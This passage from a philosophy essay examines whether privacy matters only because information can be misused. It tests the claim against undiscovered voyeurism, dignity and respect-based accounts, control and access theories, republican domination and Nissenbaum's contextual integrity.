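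A defender of the explanation can say that no actual voyeur knows how likely he is to be discovered. Foos thought his guests would never find out, and some of them probably did. This justifies condemning nearly every real voyeur, including those who are never caught, because they risked someone else's peace of mind. The explanation therefore has to be tested on a case in which discovery is impossible and the voyeur knows it.

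Calo imagines an inventor who builds a telescope so powerful that she can watch living things on a distant planet in every private detail, but she can never affect them. This doesn't worry him, although she sees as much as any peeping Tom. He thinks ordinary secret watching troubles us for two reasons. When we hear a story about it, we know about the watching, and we feel on the victim's behalf what she would feel if she knew. We also imagine the later moment when the victim finds out.

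But the telescope example removes much more than the risk, because the creatures are not human and we don't know whether they mind being seen. Suppose instead that a woman leaves Earth on a ship that can't turn back or send messages, and spends her evenings watching her former husband in his bathroom through the telescope. She knows he can never find out. If Calo's explanation is complete, this should seem as innocent as watching the creatures, but to many people it won't.

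Calo could answer that we are still skipping ahead out of habit. R. M. Hare, whose book *Moral Thinking* Doyle cites, argued that moral intuitions are trained on ordinary cases and that we shouldn't trust them in extraordinary ones. Another variation gives some reason to doubt this reply. Suppose the husband had told her before she left that she was welcome to watch. The risk is still zero, but the unease mostly disappears. It seems to depend on whether he agreed, even though his agreement changes nothing that will ever happen to him.

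Hare's followers can say that consent is normally a sign that nobody will get hurt, and that we have learned to respond to that sign. No thought experiment can rule this out. But we also learned from ordinary life to think that an act is innocent if it harms no one, and ordinary harmless acts rarely involve secretly watching people. If the intuition against the voyeur is unreliable because of how we learned it, it is not obvious why the intuition in his favour would be more reliable.

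### What a wrong without harm would be

A more direct problem for Doyle's first premise is that some acts seem wrong even though they harm nobody. Arthur Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that John Stuart Mill's harm principle, read narrowly, fails to account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. In his example, an intruder lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You didn't need the bed, but you would still have every right to object. Green discusses a much graver case from John Gardner and Stephen Shute, in which a man rapes an unconscious woman without injuring her and she never learns of it. Hardly anyone would say that the act is innocent just because she felt nothing.

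In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, the philosopher of law John Gardner examines Ripstein's later explanation of such wrongs. Ripstein holds that you have a kind of authority over your body and property, so others may enter or touch them only with your permission. Even if you didn't suffer for it, the napping intruder made a decision that was yours to make.

English and American law long treated peeping roughly this way, as an offence against property. Green thinks modern voyeurism still involves a "visual trespass", and notes that Jewish law has a term for it, *hezzek re'iyyah*. The comparison doesn't quite fit Foos, who owned the motel and watched from his own attic. He was a trespasser only if his guests had authority over who looked at them, as well as over who touched them or came into the room. Thomson's right not to be looked at would give them that authority, but then we have to suppose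 that everyone who walks down a street has waived the right.

John Draeger's account in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) can explain the difference between watching someone in the street and in the bedroom. He considers voyeurism "something of a moral misdemeanor", worrying mainly when it comes with harm, deceit or some other failing. But he thinks it remains troubling even without harm or deceit, because people can use social conventions to show disrespect. His main example is the legend of Lady Godiva, who rode naked through Coventry to persuade her husband to lower the townspeople's taxes. In one version, the townspeople chose to stay behind closed shutters out of respect for her, but Tom drilled a hole in his. Someone who rides naked through a town can't usually complain about being seen, but Tom's look was an insult because everyone else had agreed not to look.

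Draeger's approach also suggests why the case of the distant planet seems different from that of the former husband's bathroom. The inventor shares no conventions with the creatures she watches, so she cannot flout any. The disrespect doesn't have to involve sex. In a Frank O'Connor story that Green retells, two boys spy on a young couple from an attic, perhaps hoping to see them make love, and find them praying. One of the boys is ashamed and realises that he has intruded on something personal, even though the couple have not noticed him and he has learned nothing that anyone could use.

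Someone can be insulted without ever learning of it, odd as that may seem. A man who sneers at a colleague behind her back treats her with contempt whether or not she hears of it. A more serious limitation of Draeger's account is that conventions could have been different. In a place with no custom of looking away, Tom would have had nothing to flout, and the account does not show that such a place would be worse than Coventry.

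Even if the perfect voyeur wrongs his victim, it doesn't follow that her privacy had final value. Gardner points out that authority over property needs a justification, and he suggests one based on results. Giving owners wide authority may lead people to treat things better overall than any alternative, even though some owners use their authority foolishly. Under such a system, the intruder still wrongs you by ignoring your authority, even when this does no damage.

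A rule against peeping could have the same kind of basis. Green defends a legal ban partly by arguing that without one there would be more voyeurism, and so more victims who find out and suffer. A defender of premise 1 can therefore agree that the perfect voyeur violates people's right not to be watched in their bedrooms, but maintain that this right exists only because watchers so often do harm. Showing that the voyeur acted wrongly is thus not enough to refute premise 1.

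## Dignity and respect for persons

Several lawyers and philosophers hold that a man who spies on a woman fails to treat her as a person, and that this would be wrong even if spying never led to anything worse. Their objection is more direct than one based on the harm that peepers often do. If they are right, people may have a reason unrelated to misuse to want others to look away, and premise 1 would be in doubt.

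### Bloustein's answer to Prosser

In 1960 William Prosser, the leading American authority on torts, tried to classify the privacy cases decided since Warren and Brandeis wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four wrongs he found: intruding on someone's seclusion or private affairs, disclosing embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light, and using someone's likeness for gain. He thought these wrongs harmed only familiar interests in reputation, peace of mind and intangible property.

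Edward Bloustein replied in *Privacy as an Aspect of Human Dignity* (1964) that a single principle, human dignity, could unify the law of privacy, which a federal judge had compared to a "haystack in a hurricane". His best evidence came from intrusion cases. Prosser thought that the law gives a remedy for intrusion because it causes mental distress. According to an essay in *The Internet Revolution and Jewish Law*, edited by Walter Jacob, Prosser was therefore puzzled when courts let people win without having suffered serious distress. Bloustein thought that these people could win because the intrusion itself had affronted their dignity.

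Bloustein applied this to childbirth. The political theorist Mark Tunick quotes him as writing that a woman's right to give birth without unwanted onlookers "does not turn on the desire to protect her emotional equanimity". She may be too exhausted to care who is in the room, but on his view a man who has no business there still affronts her. The court decisions are weaker evidence than he supposed, however, because distress is hard to prove and judges might sensibly presume it rather than require victims to prove it.

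Bloustein also wrote that a man whose home others may enter at will "has less human dignity on that account". Here he seems to use "dignity" differently, to mean a condition that people can lose, such as composure or independence of mind. An intruder can disregard the standing that everyone has as a person, but can't reduce it. Bloustein thought that someone whose every thought was open to public scrutiny would no longer be an individual. This is a prediction about the effects of exposure, which the wide instrumental view can easily accommodate. Only dignity in the sense of standing could make a single, undiscovered act of watching wrong.

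Posner treats the matter as psychological. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, he imagines a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw nude photographs taken of her in secret, which were then destroyed. He counts her distress as a real harm, but thinks it may have no more rational basis than nightmares after a horror film. Bloustein could reply that nothing in the nightmare happened, whereas the stranger did look at her without her permission. That is probably closer to how the woman would describe her complaint, although it doesn't prove that the complaint is justified.

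### Benn's hidden watcher

Bloustein says little about what exactly an intruder does that is disrespectful. Stanley Benn gave an answer in *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971). According to Tunick, he appealed to respect for persons because he thought that utility couldn't support an objection to secret watching that does no harm. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People decide what to do partly in the light of who is there. A man alone in his kitchen may sing, but with a guest in the room he may keep quiet.
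2. A hidden watcher changes the man's situation, because the man now has an audience.
3. By staying hidden, the watcher prevents the man from taking this into account.
4. Someone who respects another person as a chooser does not knowingly leave him with a false picture of his situation in this way.
5. So the hidden watcher fails to respect the man as a chooser, whatever happens afterwards.

None of this depends on nudity or on the watcher learning a secret. The same reasoning explains why a bird-watcher in a hide does nothing wrong, since birds have no views about being watched. Benn's paper opens with a comic verse that imagines otherwise, in which an ornithologist's manners offend a pair of mating birds.

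Someone who agrees with Doyle that this argument fails can ask which of the singer's choices was thwarted, since he decided to sing and did. His ignorance did him no harm, unlike that of a man who accepts a drink without knowing that it contains a sedative. Step 4 is also too strong. Friends who hide in a woman's flat before her birthday party knowingly let her walk in with a false picture of her situation, and hardly anyone would accuse them of disrespect.

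We can save Benn's argument by narrowing step 4. The friends have good reason to think that the woman won't mind, while the typical hidden watcher hides because he expects the other person to object and wants to watch anyway. Hiding for that reason seems disrespectful even when the other person's plans succeed. Suppose a host makes soup with beef stock but tells a vegetarian guest that it contains no meat. She enjoys it and never finds out. All her plans for the evening succeed too, but the host has treated her decision about what to eat as an obstacle.

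So Doyle's side must do more than point out that the singer's choices succeeded. But the narrower argument also proves less. The watcher disrespects the singer by overriding the singer's wish to be alone, even if the singer has that wish only because he fears gossip. Benn's argument can therefore show that perfect voyeurism, secret watching that nobody ever discovers, wrongs the person watched, without showing that being unobserved has any value apart from safety. It also needs some limit on which wishes count. A woman's former friends do not wrong her by remembering her, even if she wishes they would never think about her.

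Benn's argument gives no reason to object to open watching. Tunick imagines a police device that works from a distance and reveals only whether someone is carrying a certain illegal substance. Some authorities think that an innocent person has no complaint when the police point it at her. Tunick disagrees, because he thinks they take something of value from her even though she feels no ill effects. Benn's argument could support him if the police used the device secretly, but not if they announced on television that they scan everyone, because then nobody would have a false picture of the situation.

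Tunick also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, whose argument does apply to open inquiries. Wolff thinks some questions are insulting because they imply that the person being asked can't be trusted. He objects to asking people on welfare humiliating questions about why they have no job, and would accept some unfair payments to avoid asking them. The claimants know what the officials are doing, which is part of the humiliation.

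### Reiman and Floridi

Thomson explained privacy through people's rights over their belongings and their persons. Jeffrey Reiman, in *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood*, thought she had the order wrong, because people must first regard their bodies and lives as their own. Kahn, in *Privacy as a Legal Principle of Identity Maintenance*, quotes Reiman's definition of privacy as a social ritual that gives an individual the "moral title to his existence". For example, a mother who knocks on her teenage son's door acknowledges in a small way that what goes on behind it is his own business.

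Reiman thinks the ritual of privacy helps turn infants into persons and confirms the standing of people who are already persons. The claim about infants needs evidence. Many children have grown up in one-room houses and still become persons, so the ritual must be able to take very modest forms. Reiman points to institutions that strip inmates of everything private and so destroy their sense of self. But these institutions also take away people's clothes and freedom, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the loss of privacy.

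The claim about adults depends less on psychology. Reiman holds that even prisoners in solitary confinement have a right to privacy. They have more solitude than anyone could want, but a guard who can look in whenever he likes need not acknowledge that their lives are their own. It is less clear how much privacy this recognition requires. Reiman says people must control "whether and by whom my body is experienced, in some significant places". Tunick objects that a society could meet this condition and still permit body-cavity searches, as long as people could sometimes go home and draw the curtains.

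Luciano Floridi makes a similar case for personal data. According to a lecture abstract in *Keynote Address*, published by the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, he thinks the law should base privacy directly on dignity, rather than through other rights such as property or free expression. Floridi (2016), *On Human Dignity as a Foundation for the Right to Privacy*, was written just after the European Parliament approved the General Data Protection Regulation, and Article 88 of the regulation requires safeguards for people's dignity, particularly in matters such as monitoring at work. Basing privacy on dignity has an advantage there, because the employer usually owns the computers and employees could not easily claim privacy as a property right.

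Floridi concedes that dignity may be even more obscure than privacy, in which case it would explain nothing. He therefore offers an account of human nature in which people are easily damaged or reshaped and their lives consist mostly of information. On this account, a breach of privacy affects what a person is, not just what she has. This is hard to believe when nobody discovers the breach. A clerk who secretly reads a woman's medical file changes none of the facts about her. The abstract of *On human dignity as a foundation for the right to privacy* makes the more plausible claim that people need privacy to flourish and to build a sense of self. But that is a claim about what privacy does for people, and the clerk may not have interfered with the woman's flourishing or her sense of self.

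### A nurse, an exhibitionist and an admirer

A nurse who washes a patient sees more of his body than most voyeurs would. He loses some privacy, but she doesn't affront him, so Bloustein can't say that exposure is an affront in itself. If the patient is awake, Benn can point out that she conceals nothing. An unconscious patient is a harder case for Benn, because the patient doesn't know that anyone is looking and never agreed to it. Presumably the nurse doesn't affront him because she has a reason for looking that he would accept if he woke up. A porter who lifted the sheet out of curiosity would have no such reason.

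Reiman's account fits the nurse's case better. She draws the curtain, uncovers only the part of the patient's body she is washing, and covers it again afterward, even if he will never know. This hides very little from her, but by doing it she acknowledges that the body is his. Floridi could similarly distinguish reading a patient's chart to check a dose from reading it to pass the time.

If a man undresses at a lit window because he hopes the neighbours will look, those who do look don't violate his privacy. Someone who thinks of dignity as decorum might say that he is degrading himself, but that is a different complaint. Similarly, Green notes that to convict Peeping Tom of voyeurism, a prosecutor would typically have to show that he violated an expectation of privacy, which Lady Godiva may not have had.

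The case is harder when the watcher doesn't know that the other person would welcome him. Suppose a landlord drills a hole and watches a lodger who would have been delighted to be watched. He has overridden no objection of hers, but only by luck. We can criticise him for not caring whether she minded, though it would be odd to say she has much to complain about. Benn's account, with the narrower step 4, implies roughly this conclusion.

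An admirer seems to present the opposite problem, because he thinks highly of the person he watches. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) imagines a famously beautiful model called David. The head of government, persuaded by a book on utilitarianism, has David filmed continuously against his will for a television channel, which the public loves. Munch suspects that many people would think David had been wronged.

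Nobody in this story has a low opinion of David, but people can admire someone and still ignore what he wants. A devoted student does this if he hides behind a curtain to hear a great pianist practise. Benn's argument applies to the student, because he conceals from the pianist that she has an audience. It does not apply to David once he knows about the cameras, but Bloustein's argument does. Tunick quotes a passage from a Canadian case in which a person caught by a roving photographer is described as reduced to a "spectacle" for others, and David is still a spectacle when his audience adores him.

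### Whether dignity explains anything

Critics of dignity accounts suspect that calling something an affront to dignity is just another way of saying that it is wrong. Tunick points out that philosophers often define an indignity as a failure to respect someone, but thieves and liars also fail to respect people, and not every theft or lie is an indignity. If we narrow the definition to the kind of disrespect people show when they violate privacy, we still haven't explained why violating privacy is wrong.

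The word "private" can make an argument circular in the same way. Benn distinguishes two senses of the word. A couple in the bushes do something in private only if nobody sees them, while a person's private affairs are those that others shouldn't inquire into without consent. In the second sense, calling something private already implies that others should keep out, so adding that prying is an affront gives no further reason.

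Benn's argument about the hidden watcher avoids this circularity because he describes the watcher as concealing an audience from someone who would object, without using the words "private" or "affront". Bloustein's general principle is more vulnerable to the objection, but it identifies something that other explanations miss. Tunick describes a horribly disfigured man who wears a mask and a Muslim woman who wears a veil. Exposing their faces against their will may damage their reputations, but that doesn't seem to be the main complaint, since the man has already resigned himself to what people think of his appearance and the woman has no defect to hide.

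Even a clear affront to dignity doesn't settle what to do. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld visual body-cavity searches of inmates after visits. Justice Marshall, dissenting, called them one of the most "grievous offenses against personal dignity". Tunick agrees they are an indignity but thinks they could be justified if they saved many lives. He complains that dignity theorists say little about how to weigh indignity against benefits like this.

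A separate difficulty is that conventions differ about what counts as an affront. Bloustein considered it an affront to watch a birth or enter someone's home at will, but television has since broadcast live births, and Tunick says that colonial New Englanders and the Javanese commonly entered neighbours' houses without knocking. If the same act is an insult in one place and good manners in another, dignity doesn't seem to tell us which acts are wrong.

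A defender can compare privacy with language. Insults sound different in different languages, but someone who knowingly says one to a person who understands it has still insulted him. Likewise, a Bostonian who walks into a neighbour's bedroom unannounced can't excuse himself by saying it would be acceptable in Java. This comparison works well for Reiman, since rituals always vary. Benn's argument also depends on custom, though less directly, because people who never expect to be alone are not deceived when someone looks in.

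A drawback of this defence is that it gives us little ground for criticising a society just because it has few privacy rules. We can still criticise a society that applies its rules unequally. For example, a master who always knocks before entering his guests' rooms but never before entering his servants' rooms is using the local custom to treat the servants as lesser people.

### Causing respect and expressing it

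Even if these objections fail and privacy matters because of dignity, privacy may still seem to be only a means. Van der Sloot (2014), in *Privacy as Human Flourishing*, observes that people commonly see privacy as instrumental to freedom, dignity and autonomy. If that is right, Bloustein and the others have only added dignity to the goods that privacy serves, and the wide instrumental view can accept everything they say.

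An act can express respect without being a means of producing it. Suppose a landlord takes a pill that fills him with respect for his tenant, and then walks in on her in the bath without knocking. If knocking were valuable only because it produced respectful feelings, the pill would be a good substitute. But the tenant would rightly say that he hadn't respected her, whatever he felt. Knocking and waiting for an answer is part of respecting someone in that situation.

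People can express respect without anyone else knowing. Someone who finds a diary in a coffee shop and chooses not to open it respects its owner, even if she never learns that anyone picked it up. This restraint doesn't affect her or produce dignity as a separate good. On this reading, privacy has constitutive value because it is part of treating people with respect.

Julie Inness takes a similar view in *A Response to Some Philosophical Questions About Privacy*. She writes that privacy "embodies our respect for persons as emotional beings", and denies that its value comes from respect for people as rational choosers. This helps to explain why reading a stranger's love letters seems worse than reading her shopping list, since the letters concern what she loves and cares about. Benn's argument gives no reason to distinguish the two if the stranger would object equally to both.

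The expressive reading gives people a reason to want others to look away even when nobody would misuse what they saw, so anyone who accepts it must reject premise 1. But people can show respect in different ways, such as bowing or shaking hands, so perhaps a society could let everyone watch everyone and replace privacy with another sign of respect. Reiman could reply that the ritual isn't arbitrary, because just as an apology has to acknowledge the wrong, a ritual that recognises a person's life as her own has to let her keep some of it to herself. This seems plausible, but it supports only some privacy in some places.

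On this account, the value of privacy also lies in how other people behave, not in being unobserved itself. If the wind blows a bathroom door open and a passer-by sees in before he can turn away, the woman inside has lost some privacy, though nobody has disrespected her. If that loss matters, it must be for a reason other than disrespect.

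## Control, access and power over others

When the wind blows a bathroom door open, the woman inside loses some privacy, although nobody has disrespected her. We could describe her loss as being seen by a passer-by, or as losing control over who sees her. These usually happen together, but if the street is empty, she couldn't stop anyone from looking in, yet nobody does.

On an access account, the woman whose latch gave way has lost no privacy, because people lose privacy only when someone perceives or learns something about them. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison wrote in 1980 that a person has perfect privacy when he is "completely inaccessible to others". Anita Allen describes privacy as a degree of inaccessibility to other people's senses and surveillance devices. On a control account, the woman lost privacy as soon as the latch gave way. Alan Westin defined privacy in 1967 as people's claim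 to decide "when, how and to what extent" others learn about them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classic definition.

This difference affects what critics of premise 1, the claim that privacy matters only because other people can use information to do harm, have to explain. Critics who hold an access account have to explain why being seen or known is bad even when nobody takes advantage of it. Those who hold a control account have to explain why lacking a say is bad, which may be easier, since people often want a say even when they would be happy with what others decide for them.

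### A crevasse, a diary and a confidence

On Gavison's definition, a climber who falls into a crevasse where nobody can see, hear or reach her has perfect privacy, which sounds odd. Control theorists can explain this by saying that she wants to let someone in and can't. But it may sound odd only because privacy is not what she needs, just as it sounds odd to say that a man drowning in a lake has plenty of fresh water. In *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, Mainz (2021) similarly thinks that Fried's castaway has privacy in a perfectly sensible sense. Even Westin described solitary confinement as "too much" privacy, although prisoners in solitary can determine very little.

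Macnish's diary example is a problem for the view that privacy is control. A stranger picks up a woman's diary in a coffee shop and returns it unread. For half an hour she could not have stopped the stranger from reading it, so on this view she lost some privacy, even though nobody learned anything about her.

In 1983, William Parent raised another problem for control accounts. A woman freely tells a friend intimate details about herself. She exercises control, because she decides what to say and to whom, yet Parent thinks she gives up much of her privacy. The usual reply is that she does lose some control, because the friend might repeat what she said. Mainz discusses a case of David Matheson's that blocks this reply. In it, the woman is so intimidating that her friend would never dare to repeat anything, and she can also wipe the friend's memory whenever she likes. She keeps full control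 over the information even though her friend knows it.

Björn Lundgren used the diary and the confidence to pose a dilemma for control theorists. If they say that the woman has less privacy because she has less control than before, they must say the same about the owner of the diary. They could instead say that privacy depends on whether others respect a person's claim to control. That gives the right answer about the diary, but it implies that the woman loses no privacy by telling a respectful friend, and that a couple who accidentally leave a webcam running lose none if all their viewers are respectful. Lundgren agrees that people lose privacy every time they give someone access, but he objects that control theorists can't explain this loss without getting the diary wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly describes him as objecting to control accounts because they imply this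 loss.

Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, replies that there is more than one kind of control. He borrows John Locke's case of a man who decides to stay in a room with someone whose company he enjoys, not knowing that the door is locked. The man couldn't have left, but staying was still his own doing. Menges thinks a person likewise has privacy about a fact as long as, if the information reaches anyone, she is the right kind of source of that flow. The diary's owner kept her privacy because nobody learned anything from it, and the woman who confided in her friend kept hers because the information came from her. On Menges's account, even the philosopher Peter Railton lost no privacy when he spoke about his depression in a public lecture and let others put the text online.

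Mainz finds Menges's account hard to accept. He imagines a town in which outsiders wiretap every home against the residents' will. The residents then all choose to move into glass houses, and the eavesdroppers stand outside and watch them instead. On Menges's account, the residents have regained their privacy, because they chose to live this way. It seems more natural to say that they have hardly any privacy left and that this is their own fault. Menges doesn't settle what makes someone the right kind of source, so he might deny that people qualify if eavesdroppers have worn them down. But some residents may have moved for unrelated reasons, such as wanting more light, and this reply wouldn't apply to them.

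### The right to control

Much of this dispute disappears if we separate privacy from the right to privacy. In *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2022) defend a control account of the right only. Mainz combines this with an access account of privacy itself. On this combined view, the woman who confides in a friend has less privacy, but the friend hasn't violated her right, because she chose to tell.

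On one account, the relevant kind of control is "negative control", which a person lacks, roughly, when someone else tries to get her information and she can't stop him. This account avoids an objection Thomson raised to control accounts. She imagined a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls. The woman next door loses control over who looks at her, but he doesn't violate her right to privacy until he points the device at her house. She doesn't lose negative control while the device sits in a drawer, because he hasn't yet tried to get her information. The account also covers attempts that fail by luck. Suppose Smith taps Jones's telephone while Jones is away for several months. Smith learns nothing because there are no calls to hear, but he still seems to violate Jones's right.

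Munch and Lundgren independently found almost identical counterexamples to the definition. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt concede the counterexamples are genuine, but don't think they have to give up the idea. They have also moved closer to Thomson. Mainz now holds that a violation requires an actual loss of privacy, which makes it hard to see how Smith committed one. Anyone who thinks a peeping Tom wrongs a woman hiding under the bed has reason to prefer Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's earlier view.

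Lundgren objects to defining privacy in terms of access and the right to privacy in terms of control. He argues that if privacy is a matter of access, a right to control must be a right to something other than privacy. Mainz answers by comparing the right to privacy with the rights of owners. The owner of a garden has a right to decide who enters it, even though having that control is different from nobody entering.

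In *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, Lundgren (2021) tries to explain why control seems to matter without adopting a control account. Suppose a prisoner's cell has a hatch that only a guard can open. Even if the guard never opens it, many people will feel that it infringes the prisoner's right to privacy. Lundgren suggests that the hatch puts the prisoner at risk of being seen, and that a right to limited access can include a right against substantial risks of access. Similarly, a hacker who breaks the security on someone's cloud storage violates that person's right even if nobody looks at the files. If the hatch is a dummy that can't open, there is no risk, but the prisoner doesn't know that. Lundgren shows how to extend the right to cover the prisoner's uncertainty, but suspects that this confuses a right to privacy with a right to know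 that one has privacy.

Mainz points out that negative control seems to give people rights even over facts that nobody could misuse. This helps critics of premise 1, but they still need to say why anyone should care about controlling such facts.

### What control is good for

Marmor thinks people should care about privacy because they have an interest in controlling how they present themselves, which requires an environment where information flows fairly predictably. In his summary, which the blog post *Marmor on Privacy* reproduces, he concludes that manipulating that environment violates people's right to privacy when it reduces their control without justification.

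According to Marmor, people need this control because they need some choice about how close they are to others. Suppose a woman who has recovered from anorexia joins a choir where nobody knows about it, and she likes being just another alto. Then the conductor looks through her medical records and tells the other singers. They are very kind about it. They watch what she eats at the interval and ask in a concerned tone how she is. She can no longer be just another alto, even though everyone wishes her well and nobody has cheated or sacked her.

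Marmor even denies that fear of misuse is directly a matter of privacy. Munch quotes him as saying that medical privacy laws protect people from employers and insurers who might use their records against them, but that this is "an additional concern". Marmor's view is almost the reverse of premise 1. Munch thinks Marmor goes too far, because someone can do wrong just by looking for information that he or others might abuse, whether or not he finds any. Munch compares this to Scanlon's case of a man who buys rat poison to kill his wife. The purchase hurts nobody, but it is still wrong as a step in the plan.

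One objection is that Marmor's interest covers too much. A barber who ruins a man's hair the day before his wedding leaves him with much less control over how he presents himself, but doesn't invade his privacy. Marmor can answer that the barber hasn't interfered with the flow of information. A more serious problem is that the interest explains some violations better than others. The woman in the choir sees the other singers every week, so how close she is to them matters a great deal to her. A motel guest will never deal with the man spying on her from the attic, so he takes away very little of her choice about how close to be to other people, yet his spying seems worse than the gossip about the singer.

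Beate Roessler bases the value of privacy on autonomy, which means roughly being at least part-author of one's own life. She thinks autonomy requires privacy in people's decisions, in their homes and in what others know about them. The last of these gives people what she calls a "horizon of expectations" about what others know. Suppose a priest is wondering whether to leave the Church. He raises the subject in general terms with an old friend to see how she reacts, not knowing that she has secretly read his letters to the bishop. She plays along and wants only to help, but he has chosen what to say on the false assumption that she doesn't already know what he is considering.

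The friend could have corrected this assumption by telling him that she had read the letters. His expectations would then have been accurate, but he would still have lost the chance to decide whether and when she found out. Roessler can say that such decisions are part of running one's own life, not just a means to it. If so, privacy has constitutive value as a part of autonomy. This is plausible for the priest, who cares about who knows of his doubts almost as much as about the doubts themselves, but less plausible for someone's shoe size.

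However, autonomy doesn't seem to explain every privacy violation. A carer who photographs a woman with advanced dementia in the bath, and keeps the pictures to himself, violates her privacy, but she may no longer make any plans that he could upset. It is also hard to explain in terms of autonomy why a hacker who secretly reads a healthy woman's medical file violates her privacy. Mainz sets out a version of the autonomy account that uses Joseph Raz's theory, in which autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options and the independence to choose among them. The hacker takes away the woman's option of keeping the file from him, but Raz requires only an adequate range, and she still has almost all her other options.

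A pluralist, who holds that violations of privacy are wrong for several reasons, can accept these counterexamples and keep the argument. Autonomy can then explain why the friend wronged the priest without explaining why the carer acted wrongly. Munch treats pluralism as a fairly uncontroversial assumption. He argues that violations are wrong because intruders risk uncovering facts that people could abuse, and sometimes because intruders fail to respect people's commitments to their relationships.

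Pluralism can make privacy too easy to defend, because a defender can answer any counterexample by adding another reason to the list. The case of the woman with dementia still needs an explanation, and dignity seems the obvious candidate. But premise 1 says that misuse is the *only* reason privacy matters, so critics can refute it without a theory that covers every case. They need just one good reason unrelated to misuse, and the woman in the choir seems to have one. Someone who holds the wide instrumental view can agree, since her control over what the rest of the choir knew was valuable at least as a means of keeping them at the distance she wanted.

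### The clerk who opens no files

Republicans, in the sense that political philosophers give the word, think that people can have a complaint even when nobody looks at anything or tries to. They hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life whenever he likes, whether or not he ever does. Their standard example is the slave of a kind master, who may do as he pleases all day but had better keep his master in a good mood. Applied to privacy, the argument goes roughly as follows:

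1. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her life at will and only his own wishes hold him back.
2. Someone who knows enough about a person, or can find it out whenever he likes, can interfere in her life at will, for example by exposing her.
3. So he dominates her even if he never uses what he knows.
4. People have reason not to want anyone to dominate them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Andrew Roberts, who defends a republican account of privacy, as writing that privacy is a "pre-requisite for effective participation in political life". Republicans will therefore see each person's privacy as a collective good. If a councillor knows that the mayor can read her letters, she may hesitate to oppose him, and then the whole town loses an opponent of the mayor. Munch mentions a related proposal by Carissa Véliz that the right to privacy is a right to "robust" privacy.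 On a republican reading, people lack robust privacy if their privacy depends on someone else's goodwill.

Suppose a town clerk holds the only keys to everyone's medical records, letters and bank statements. She has never opened a file and never will, because she thinks it would be wrong. On an access account, nobody in the town has lost any privacy. Menges would agree, because no information has flowed to anyone. The clerk hasn't violated anyone's right to negative control either, since she hasn't tried to read anything. Lundgren's approach considers how likely it is that someone will open the files, which is very unlikely while this clerk holds the keys. But republicans will say that she dominates the whole town, and those who define privacy as an effective choice over who learns what will say that everyone has lost some privacy.

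If the townspeople know about the files, they may laugh at the clerk's jokes and put up with her barking dog. That is a real harm, but it comes from the fear that she might open a file. If they were as sure of her character as we are supposed to be in this example, they could complain about the dog. Republicans must therefore identify something that would still be wrong without that fear. They can say that the townspeople are safe only because the clerk is good, just as a tenant without a lease keeps his home only because his landlord is kind. But tenants want leases mostly because landlords change their minds, and we have stipulated that the clerk won't.

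Republicans also have to explain why friends don't dominate each other. A woman's best friend probably knows enough to ruin her, and most of the ways the friend could do it are legal. Republicans can reply that friends usually know comparable things about each other, so neither has more power over the other. The clerk is different because she can read everyone's letters while nobody can read hers. This is a better reply than saying that the woman chose to tell her friend, which republicans can't rely on because a man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave.

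The republican argument for privacy may support only a wide instrumental view, depending on why domination is bad. Domination may be a harm in itself, because living at someone's mercy makes people's lives worse. Privacy would then be a means of preventing that harm, and other means might work as well. A town whose clerk can read residents' files at will could require a judge's permission and a second key before anyone opened one. The clerk would lose that power, although the files would contain just as much as before. Republican theorists can reply that this works better for files than for knowledge, because a clerk who has already read about a man's affair will still know about it after the second key is added.

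Domination may instead be a wrong in the relationship between two people, even if it makes neither of them worse off. This fits the slave better, since his complaint against a kind master isn't about being badly off. If people can't be equals while one of them can look into the other's life at will, privacy has constitutive value as part of being equals. But if there is a wrong, someone must have committed it, and the clerk is probably not to blame, since the keys may have come with the job. It makes more sense to blame the council for giving all the keys to one person, or the clerk if she refuses to hand one over.

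On either reading, republicans can accept premise 1, which is about what other people *can* do with information, and still reject the conclusion, because premise 2 is only about what they actually do. Their argument therefore works well against a transparent society whose members merely happen to behave well, but it has no force where misuse is impossible. The woman who watches her former husband from a ship that can't turn back or send messages has no power over him, so if she wrongs him, it isn't by dominating him.

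## Norms for each social setting (contextual integrity)

People must tell the tax office what they earn, yet few think this violates their privacy. If a neighbour asked, many would tell him to mind his own business. An access account doesn't explain the difference, because the neighbour would learn no more than the tax office does. A control account seems to imply that the tax office is the greater threat to privacy, since people can refuse to tell the neighbour but not the tax office.

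In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that each social setting has its own norms about what people may find out and whom they may tell, and that protecting privacy means keeping to those norms. She built on Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", that goods such as medical care and political office should go to people for different reasons. She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which is hard to condemn under other theories because anyone in the street can already see the people there.

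In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) thinks the right to privacy is a right to have information about oneself flow appropriately, not a right to control it or restrict access to it. She has no general preference for secrecy. Cryptographers often imagine an eavesdropper called Eve listening to Alice and Bob. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that Eve doesn't always violate their privacy. Eve could, for instance, be their interpreter.

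On this theory, a woman who tells her doctor about a lump in her breast gives up no privacy, whereas on an access account she gives up some for a good reason. This disagreement is partly about what the word "privacy" means. Nissenbaum's theory is easiest to compare with the others if we treat it as an account of when people violate someone's privacy, not of when someone loses it. Nissenbaum (2007) offered it as a way of evaluating flows of information and not as a full definition of privacy, though by 2019 she was defining privacy as contextual integrity.

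### Who tells whom what, and on what condition

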